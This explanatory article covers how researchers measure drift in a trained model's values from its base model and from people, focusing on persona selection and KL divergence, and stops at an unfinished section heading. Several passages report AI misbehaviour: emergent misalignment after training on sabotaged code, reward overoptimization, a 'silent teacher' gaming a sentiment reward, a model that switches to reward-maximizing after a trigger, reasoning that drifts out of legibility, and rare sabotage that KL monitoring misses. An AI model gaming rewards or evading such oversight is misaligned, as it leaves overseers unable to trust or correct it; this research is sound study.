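# Measuring how far a trained model's values sit from its base model and from humans

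## What does it mean to say that a model's values are far from its base model, or from people?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in two phases. First, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text, most of it written by people, and researchers call the result a base model. In the second phase, called post-training, developers train the base model further until it answers as an assistant. The base model and the resulting trained model often answer the same question differently, including questions about values, such as whether a country should stop immigration or whether the world is a safe place.

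Researchers can compare a model's values with those of its base model or those of people to measure how large the difference is and which way it goes. Although the base model learned from what people wrote, these are separate references, and a single change can bring a model closer to its base model while taking it further from people.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on instructions paired with example responses, making those responses more probable. Preference optimization uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives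 a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

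A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment in its training, and comparing checkpoints lets researchers say at which stage a change happened. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoints from every stage of a family of models, along with the training data. Models described as "after post-training" can have quite different training histories, because the stages and their order vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Apertus 1.5 8B, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and OLMo 2 7B, which went through it after DPO. One version of OLMo 3 skipped SFT. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints from seven families, and the last stage it compares is DPO for four families and some form of reinforcement learning for the other three.

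The base model is also not always a clear starting point. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, has no public base model, so outsiders cannot measure its distance from one. InternLM2's developers released two base models, the assistant's parent and one with additional pretraining. Comparing the assistant with the wrong one would mix the effects of the extra pretraining with those of post-training. Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on instructions and worked reasoning late in its pretraining, to prepare it for the assistant stage.

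The web text used to train base models now also includes prose written by AI assistants. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection tool over 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. They found signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. The tool misjudges some pages, but the trend is clear enough. A base model trained on recent web text probably starts out somewhat closer to an assistant than a base model from 2021 did.

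### What counts as a value

In this field, a model's values are dispositions, meaning what it tends to favour in its answers and choices. Measuring them requires only behaviour and involves no claim about inner experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a narrow account of desire, based on dispositions to behave and to form other mental states, from a wide account that also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) similarly hold that a model has a belief insofar as attributing that belief to it helps to explain and predict what it does.

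Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give a definition precise enough to compute. A value, for them, is a latent position, meaning one that nobody observes directly. What they observe is a stance, the position that a particular response takes on a particular question. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a value, whereas "What is the current immigration rate?" calls for a fact. The value of a model $\theta$ on a topic $T$ is then its average stance:

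$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]_{s \,\in\, \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

Here $x$ is a question on the topic $T$, $y$ is the model's response, and $p(s \mid x, y, T)$ is the probability that the response takes stance $s$ on the topic (support, neutral or oppose), as judged by a second language model. The average runs over many questions and several responses to each, giving three numbers that sum to one. A model with 0.5 for support, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose on immigration has a fairly pro-immigration value by this measure.

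The definition is limited by its three labels. A response that weighs both sides and one that declines to take a side can both count as neutral, though most people would call those different attitudes. Still, the definition illustrates the general method, in which a researcher picks a set of topics, traits or outcomes and scores the model on each. The resulting list of scores is a value profile, and drift is a change in that profile between two points in training or use.

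### Why a base model has no single set of values

A profile is easiest to interpret when one character gives all the answers, but a base model has no single character. To predict a story, a speech or a forum quarrel, it has to continue the text the way its various speakers would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. From an opening line in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, the base model continued with David secretly wanting the same job and writing her a lukewarm reference. To produce that, the model needs some representation of Linda's and David's conflicting goals, neither of which is its own.

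*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the corresponding philosophical position, the simulator view, which holds that a pretrained model is an engine that can generate different characters, such as a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. The usual word for such a character is "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends while holding the same values.

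Marks and colleagues compared the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those of its base model. They wrote an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, a probability problem about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and let the model fill in how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The test shows strong preferences in the trained model that the base model lacks. However, it used only ten tasks, selected because the trained model strongly liked or disliked them, so the base model may have leanings that the test did not detect.

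When a researcher gives a base model a survey question, the answers reflect a mixture of speakers whose words might plausibly follow that text, and changing the lead-in changes the mixture. A score in the middle of the scale may come from moderate speakers or from extreme ones whose answers cancel out. The base model's profile is therefore an average for one way of prompting, and any distance measured from it depends on the prompt.

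### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this hypothesis, pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, including many guesses about whether the assistant in a dialogue is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. If the assistant gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the example, guesses that made $y$ likely gain weight and the others lose it. The result is a narrower distribution, which the context of a conversation can still shift.

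The persona selection model is attractive mainly because it explains some odd results. One is emergent misalignment, in which developers fine-tune a model on a narrow harmful task, such as slipping security holes into code, and it becomes broadly harmful, talking about hurting people or taking over the world. The persona selection model's explanation is that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training makes malicious characters more probable. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the US had 38 states.

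A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the hypothesis could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had stayed well-behaved, that would also have looked like confirmation. A co-author replied that the code looked deliberately sabotaged, and that nobody could have presented a null result on the bird names as support. The commenter conceded that the bird example was harder to explain away. The bird result seems to be decent evidence, but the theory would be better supported by predictions made in advance.

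Some findings fit the hypothesis less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models pick up arbitrary quirks from characters in training stories, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and it is hard to think of a character in the pretraining text with that habit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that the Assistant may be a patchwork of many speakers rather than one character. Marks and colleagues themselves leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They expect much more post-training to make trained models less like their base models, although they had not seen the hypothesis weaken during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

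If the hypothesis holds, a trained model's values were already available in the base model, and the measured distance between the two mostly reflects how much weight each model gives to each character. If it fails, some of the trained model's values match no character in the base model.

### Three distances

There are three distances to measure: from the trained model to its base model, from the trained model to people, and from the base model to people. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared all three by giving an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and comparing the results with the answers of 5,171 adults. The base model's scores for good, safe and alive fell inside the range typical of people, and its score for enticing was slightly below it. The trained model scored significantly lower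 than the base model on good, safe and alive, which put it below the human range, and about the same on enticing. In this case, moving the trained model back toward its base model would also move it closer to people on at least three of the four scales.

That result reflects where the base model, the trained model and people happened to lie for one pair of models and one questionnaire. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10 for some value, the base model scores 2, the trained model 6 and people 7. Further training that lowers the trained model's score to 4 halves its distance from the base model and triples its distance from people. If people score 5 instead, the same change leaves the trained model 1 point away from them, as before, but now below them. Every step back toward the base model brings the trained model closer to people only if people score 2 or less.

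In real models too, a single change can bring some answers closer to people's and move others further away. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, took three assistants and removed the internal direction along which safety training encodes refusal. On a scale from 0 to 10, the degree of mind that the models attributed to animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59, closer to the human average of 6.25. The degree of mind they attributed to chatbots rose from 2.41, just below the human average of 2.57, to 4.39, well above it. The altered models keep everything else that post-training put in, so they are not base models. On a broad survey of religion, values and well-being, the same change brought the models' answers closer to people's overall, which is a reason to look at the separate scores as well as the total.

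Earlier work reviewed in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that base models match the spread of human survey answers better than trained models do. But *SimBench* (2025) shows that base models come closest to people on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models do best where people mostly agree. A model that moved back toward its base might well match people better on abortion but worse on whether theft is wrong.

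A base model's values differ from people's because its training corpus is not a sample of a population. The corpus contains fiction, advertising and the output of earlier chatbots, and it gives more weight to people who write a lot. Developers then filter it for quality. Research cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) indicates that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

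Any claim that a model is close to human values also has to name a human reference population, because a model can move toward one population and away from another. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of respondents from each country, and treats the two countries' respondents as separate groups for this reason. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements matched those of WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) more closely than those of other countries. The claim should also say whether the model is compared with the population's average answer or with its whole spread of answers, since a model that always gives the average answer matches the average but not the spread.

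### Size and direction

A distance measures how much a model's values changed, but not in which direction. Suppose a base model's stances on immigration are 0.3 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.3 oppose. One round of post-training changes them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while a different round changes them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The two trained models are equally far from the base model, even though one leans toward supporting immigration and the other toward opposing it.

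Bhatia and colleagues keep the direction of change by subtracting the earlier score from the later one for each stance, so their "drift magnitude", despite its name, can be negative. Because the three scores always sum to one, a gain for one stance lowers the combined score of the other two. Signed changes can cancel when averaged over topics, making a model that has moved a long way in several directions look unchanged. Averaging absolute changes avoids this but loses the direction.

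A trained model returns toward its base model when its value profile drifts in the direction of the base model's profile. Researchers can calculate how much of the drift is in that direction. Measuring drift toward a human population takes a separate calculation, with that population's profile as the target.

### Four families of measurement

Researchers measure these changes in four main ways. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model give to text the trained model wrote. It gives a single number for how far the trained model has moved from the reference, which is often an already fine-tuned model rather than the base model. A trait direction, or persona vector, is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Researchers find it by contrasting responses that show a trait with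 responses that do not. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows these directions from early pretraining into the trained model. Researchers also ask the model about its values, using surveys or free-text questions whose answers they score, and turn its replies into a profile. Finally, they fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a score so that the scores predict which of two outcomes the model says it prefers. This suits questions such as which people, companies and countries AI models value most, which Phan, Mazeika and colleagues ask in *AI Values Dashboard* (2026).

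A direct comparison between a model and a human population has to use surveys, free-text answers or choices between two outcomes. People have no activations that line up with a model's, and nobody can directly read the probabilities they would give to the next word.

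## What does KL divergence from a reference model show?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two language models spread probability over the responses they could give. It is the easiest of the four kinds of measurement to run because a researcher needs only prompts and access to both models' probabilities, not a list of values, a survey or a judge. Its drawback is that it combines changes in values, style and topic into a single number.

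### Definition

For a prompt $x$, a trained model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over responses $y$ that the trained model writes. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the KL divergence as the amount of evidence an observer can expect to get from a text the trained model wrote, when trying to tell which of the two models wrote it. At 10 nats, that typically means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the trained model.

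The divergence is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

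Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A response of 500 tokens with an average of 0.01 nats per token therefore has a total of 5 nats. Some papers give the total and others the average per token, so their numbers are not comparable without the response lengths. The average can mislead because the divergence is often concentrated in a few tokens. If a trained model opens with "No" where the reference would open with "Yes", that first token may account for most of the total, since both models would continue similarly after "No".

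### Estimating it from samples

Computing KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes as intractable for two arbitrary language models. Researchers instead estimate it by drawing responses only from the trained model, computing each one's probability under both models, and averaging the log-ratios.

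This estimate is correct on average but noisy. It can even be negative, though the true divergence cannot, because the log-ratio is negative for any response that is more probable under the reference model, and a small sample may contain many of those. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average. At each position, it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which can be computed because both models already output a probability for every possible next token.

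The estimate can still miss rare behaviour. If a trained model does something in 1% of its responses, a sample of 100 responses has about a 37% chance of containing no instance of it, and the estimate will then omit almost all of that behaviour's contribution to the KL divergence.

### Swapping the two models

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a base model, asked about immigration, supports it in a third of its responses, stays neutral in a third and opposes it in a third, while the trained model always stays neutral. Looking only at the stance, the divergence with the trained model first is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 nats. With the base model first it is infinite, because the base model sometimes takes stances to which the trained model gives no probability at all. (A real model rarely gives exactly zero, so in practice the number would be large and not infinite.)

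The version with the trained model first is sensitive to behaviour that the trained model has gained. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a set of teaching slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains that it penalizes the trained model for putting probability where the reference would not. Swapping the two models makes the measure sensitive to behaviour that the trained model has lost. The swapped version is better for testing whether post-training has narrowed a base model's many characters down to one, though few developers track it. Below, the trained model comes first unless stated otherwise.

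### The penalty in training, and what the reference is

Developers mostly compute KL divergence because they train with it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual objective is the reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much reward a nat costs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the model that would maximize this objective. It is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

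$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that earns 0.2 more reward than another becomes $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times more probable relative to it than it was before. (Direct preference optimization starts from the same formula, which also allows log-ratios to be read as a reward.)

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reference in this objective is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. This is easy to miss because "base model" can also mean whichever model a training run starts from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, describe divergence from "the base model", but their language models all start from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. A KL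 value from a training log therefore normally measures how far the model moved in the last stage or so of training.

Adding up the KL divergences from each training stage does not give the final model's divergence from the base model, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose some behaviour appears in 0.1% of a base model's responses, 5% after supervised fine-tuning and 50% after reinforcement learning. Counting only that behaviour, the first stage adds 0.15 nats and the second 0.83, for a sum of 0.98, but the final model's divergence from the base model is 2.76 nats. Getting that figure requires computing it directly, with the base model as the reference.

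### Reward overoptimization

The penalty exists because the reward is only a proxy for what developers want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes heavily for a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimized models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

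They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, involves no training of the model itself: it writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the best one. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen.

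They found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different methods have done. A KL of ten nats may therefore reflect quite different amounts of change in what the model favours, depending on the training method. They also found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward reached at a given KL. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

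These results are from 2022 and used models that are now very old, but the pattern has held up since. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization and two related methods, none of which trains a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. With a loose KL constraint, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data. They also found that the length of a response predicted its log-ratio better in the tightly constrained models. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features such as length when its KL divergence is tightly limited. If so, keeping KL small may favour superficial changes over the ones that developers intended.

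The newest theory explains the square root in these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and the trained model stays within $K$ nats of the reference, the average gain in gold reward is at most

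$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part about $K$ takes only a few lines to prove. For any score $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}]$. Putting in $t$ times the reward's deviation from its mean gives a gain of at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the best choice of $t$ makes this $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

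That inequality holds for any score, not just rewards. For example, if a researcher scores responses for deference to authority and the reference model's scores are normally distributed, a divergence of $K$ nats can move the average score by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. That is 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and 2 at 2 nats.

The bound also depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the proxy. Beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ nats, more optimization stops helping because the comparisons do not contain enough information about the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew like $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, but plain $\log M$ reached 0.990, so the two can hardly be distinguished for that proxy.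 The results do rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

### Rare harm and common formatting

KL divergence weights a change by how much it alters the probabilities of text, which has little to do with how much anyone cares about it. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real model. If a behaviour has probability $q$ in the reference model's responses and $p$ in the trained model's, and nothing else changes, the divergence is

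$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a harmful act, such as helping to sabotage a user's work, rises from 0.1% of responses to 1%, it adds about 0.014 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the share of responses that open with a bulleted list from 10% to 90% adds about 1.76 nats, roughly 125 times as much. Someone watching only the total would notice the change in formatting but probably miss the tenfold increase in sabotage.

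The phrase "nothing else changes" means that the trained model words its harmful responses just as the reference model would have. Unusual wording increases the KL divergence far more. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly and found one to which Llama 2-chat, an assistant model from Meta, gives a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that behaved like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and wrote that gibberish the other 1% would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from it, whereas an extra 0.9% of fluent sabotage adds a hundredth of a nat.

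### What a small value guarantees

If the KL divergence between two models' full responses is small, the divergence between summaries of those responses is at least as small. A summary, such as a response's stance on immigration or whether it contains a harmful act, sorts the responses into groups. Sorting can discard information that would help an observer tell the models apart, but it can't add any. This result is called the data processing inequality.

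The second step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If a behaviour has probability $q$ under the reference model and $p$ under the trained model, then

$$|p - q| \;\le\; \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the probability of any behaviour, tested or not, can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the limit is 100 points, so any change is possible.

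Ten points is a lot for a behaviour that should be rare. If we know the reference model's rate, the formula from the previous illustration gives a tighter limit. The last column below shows this limit for a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of the reference model's responses.

| KL divergence on full responses | Largest possible change in any behaviour (Pinsker) | Highest possible rate of an act that the reference commits 0.1% of the time |
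|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 1.2% |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points | 13% |
| 2 nats | no limit | 39% |
| 7 nats | no limit | 100% |

Even a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, which most developers would consider tiny, allows the act to become twelve times as common. In the overoptimization experiments above, best-of-$n$ alone went up to 10 nats, so the guarantee is useless for many trained models.

KL divergence also covers only the prompts in the test. Researchers usually average it over many prompts, and an average of 0.02 nats could mean 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. A model that behaves differently only when a prompt mentions a certain company would show no divergence on a test set that never mentions that company. Divergence also adds up over the responses in a conversation, just as it does over tokens. An agent that diverges by 0.02 nats in each response can diverge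 by 2 nats over a run of 100 responses.

### When the reference model predicts people

Cohen and colleagues argue that a trained model can stay close to its base model without behaving in a recognizably human way, even though the base model learned to predict what people write. Their argument concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such explanation is a person who acts normally until some simple event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever maximizes a reward. This hypothesis fits the training data as well as an ordinary person does, because the event has not happened yet. The predictor therefore has to keep giving it some weight, and more if it is simpler to describe. A trained model can wait for such an event and then switch to maximizing reward, with a KL divergence limited by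 the length of that description. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

They also ran an experiment in which a trained model played a teacher and Mixtral's base model played the student. The teacher earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive in sentiment, and its divergence from Mixtral's base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to earn that much. Nearly all the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the base model also predicts more empty turns, and staying silent adds almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained base model above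 the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

The 10-nat teacher was still often silent, though less reliably. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the trained model was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the base model learned from. This is probably the most important result in the KL literature for comparing values, because it suggests that a trained model can be closer to its base model than to people, even though the base model imitates people.

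Kwa and colleagues give the best reason to think that the problem is limited. They treat the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can have enormous reward with almost no divergence from the reference and be no more useful than it. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, optimizing the reward with a KL penalty does increase usefulness, and the increase can be made as large as one likes by shrinking the penalty. The reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed.

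Kwa and colleagues expect the independence condition to fail in practice, and it seems to fail in the silent-teacher experiment. The sentiment reward lies between 0 and 1, so its error cannot have a heavy tail, but silence still got a decent score because the classifier could not recognize that kind of bad teaching. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about an unrealistic algorithm and that the systems they trained are too weak to show the full effect. The theory is therefore a reason for caution, and the experiment is a small but real example of behaviour becoming unfamiliar despite a low KL budget.

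### KL divergence and forgetting

KL divergence on one task would be a useful, easily computed warning if it predicted what happens to a model on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that it does for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities much better than models that reached the same score on the new task through supervised fine-tuning. KL(starting model ‖ trained model), measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the loss.

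KL and forgetting were most closely related in a toy problem, where a small network learned to sort handwritten digits into even and odd and the researchers checked whether it could still recognize pictures of clothes. A curve predicting forgetting from KL accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 34% to 58% for changes in the network's weights and 52% to 55% for changes in its activations. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

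Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works on responses the model already gives. Suppose the starting model answers correctly a quarter of the time. Of all the models that always answer correctly, the closest in KL is the one that keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest, at a distance of $\log 4$, or 1.4 nats. Reinforcement learning moves toward that model, while supervised fine-tuning moves toward whatever examples it receives, which may be far away. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. It adds that the damage from supervised fine-tuning depends on how well the teacher model suits the student. When both imitated a Qwen model, a Gemma model got worse on many more tests than another Qwen model did.

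Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) pose the most serious challenge in *Retaining by Doing*. They agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a much looser link between forgetting and KL. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, a small Llama model trained to imitate its own correct answers had a divergence of 39 nats and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. The same model trained on a larger model's answers had a divergence of 48 nats but lost 28.9 points. The link may look looser partly because Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples and pooled tasks whose divergences ranged from below 1 nat to above 1,000.

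Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a reversal, in which the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger divergence and still forgot less. This is limited evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' claim, because they used a single model of 3 billion parameters and measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas the claim is about divergence on the new task.

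On balance, a large KL divergence is a fair sign that something besides the target task has changed, but it is a poor measure of how much. Nearly all of this evidence concerns benchmark accuracy. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among the tasks a model might forget, but nobody in this debate tested whether KL predicts a change in a model's value profile.

### Language drift under reinforcement learning

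KL divergence can also grow because a model's language has changed. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and after reinforcement learning this reasoning sometimes becomes strange or unreadable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model, with human language as the first argument. They prove that reinforcement learning on checkable answers permits unlimited drift, because the reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the reasoning is worded. Supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed limit because it trains the model to match example texts.

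They also prove that capping drift always caps the reward a model can reach, and conclude that reasoning may have to become less readable as models improve. This second theorem is weaker than it sounds because of the direction of the divergence. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that always answered correctly would have infinite drift by this definition, even if it reasoned in perfect English.

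Nobody can compute the probabilities of human language as a whole, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that language drifts when a model has to discover behaviour that its base model did not have. This would also fit with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement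 learning stays close to the starting model when it can. The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, since the experiment covered only three small models and one dataset.

They then had each model read the reasoning of models trained the same way from the same base model, but with a different random seed. The Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning understood each other's reasoning less well than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that each reinforcement learning run had drifted in its own direction. Two such models could be the same number of nats from their base model and still have trouble understanding each other's reasoning.

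## Can differences in word probabilities show which values differ?

KL divergence is a sum, so a researcher can look at its terms separately. One way is to split the sum by position in the text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on competition maths problems. It found almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions under one training method, and at more than 98% under another. Another way is to compare the probabilities of every word the models could write at a single position. If a question asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, these probabilities show which answers became more or less likely, whereas the total shows only that the models differ.

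Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, turned this second way into a method for comparing values.

### The reward that would turn one model into another

The method starts from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, which reweights each of the reference model's responses by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, run this formula backwards. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

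$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the reweighted probabilities sum to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Apart from that term, the reward is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

Christian and colleagues apply this to pairs of models where neither came from the other. For any models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ that both give some probability to every response, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

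$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

with $c(x)$ again a constant for each prompt. This is the implicit reward. Nobody made Meta's Llama by training Google's Gemma, but a researcher can still compute the reward that would have done it. Since no real penalty was involved, $\beta$ only sets the scale.

Any two models have a log-ratio, even if they differ only in formatting habits, so the derivation does not show that either model is pursuing a reward. Whether the log-ratio reflects values depends on which words score highest and lowest.

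### Weighting the log-ratio

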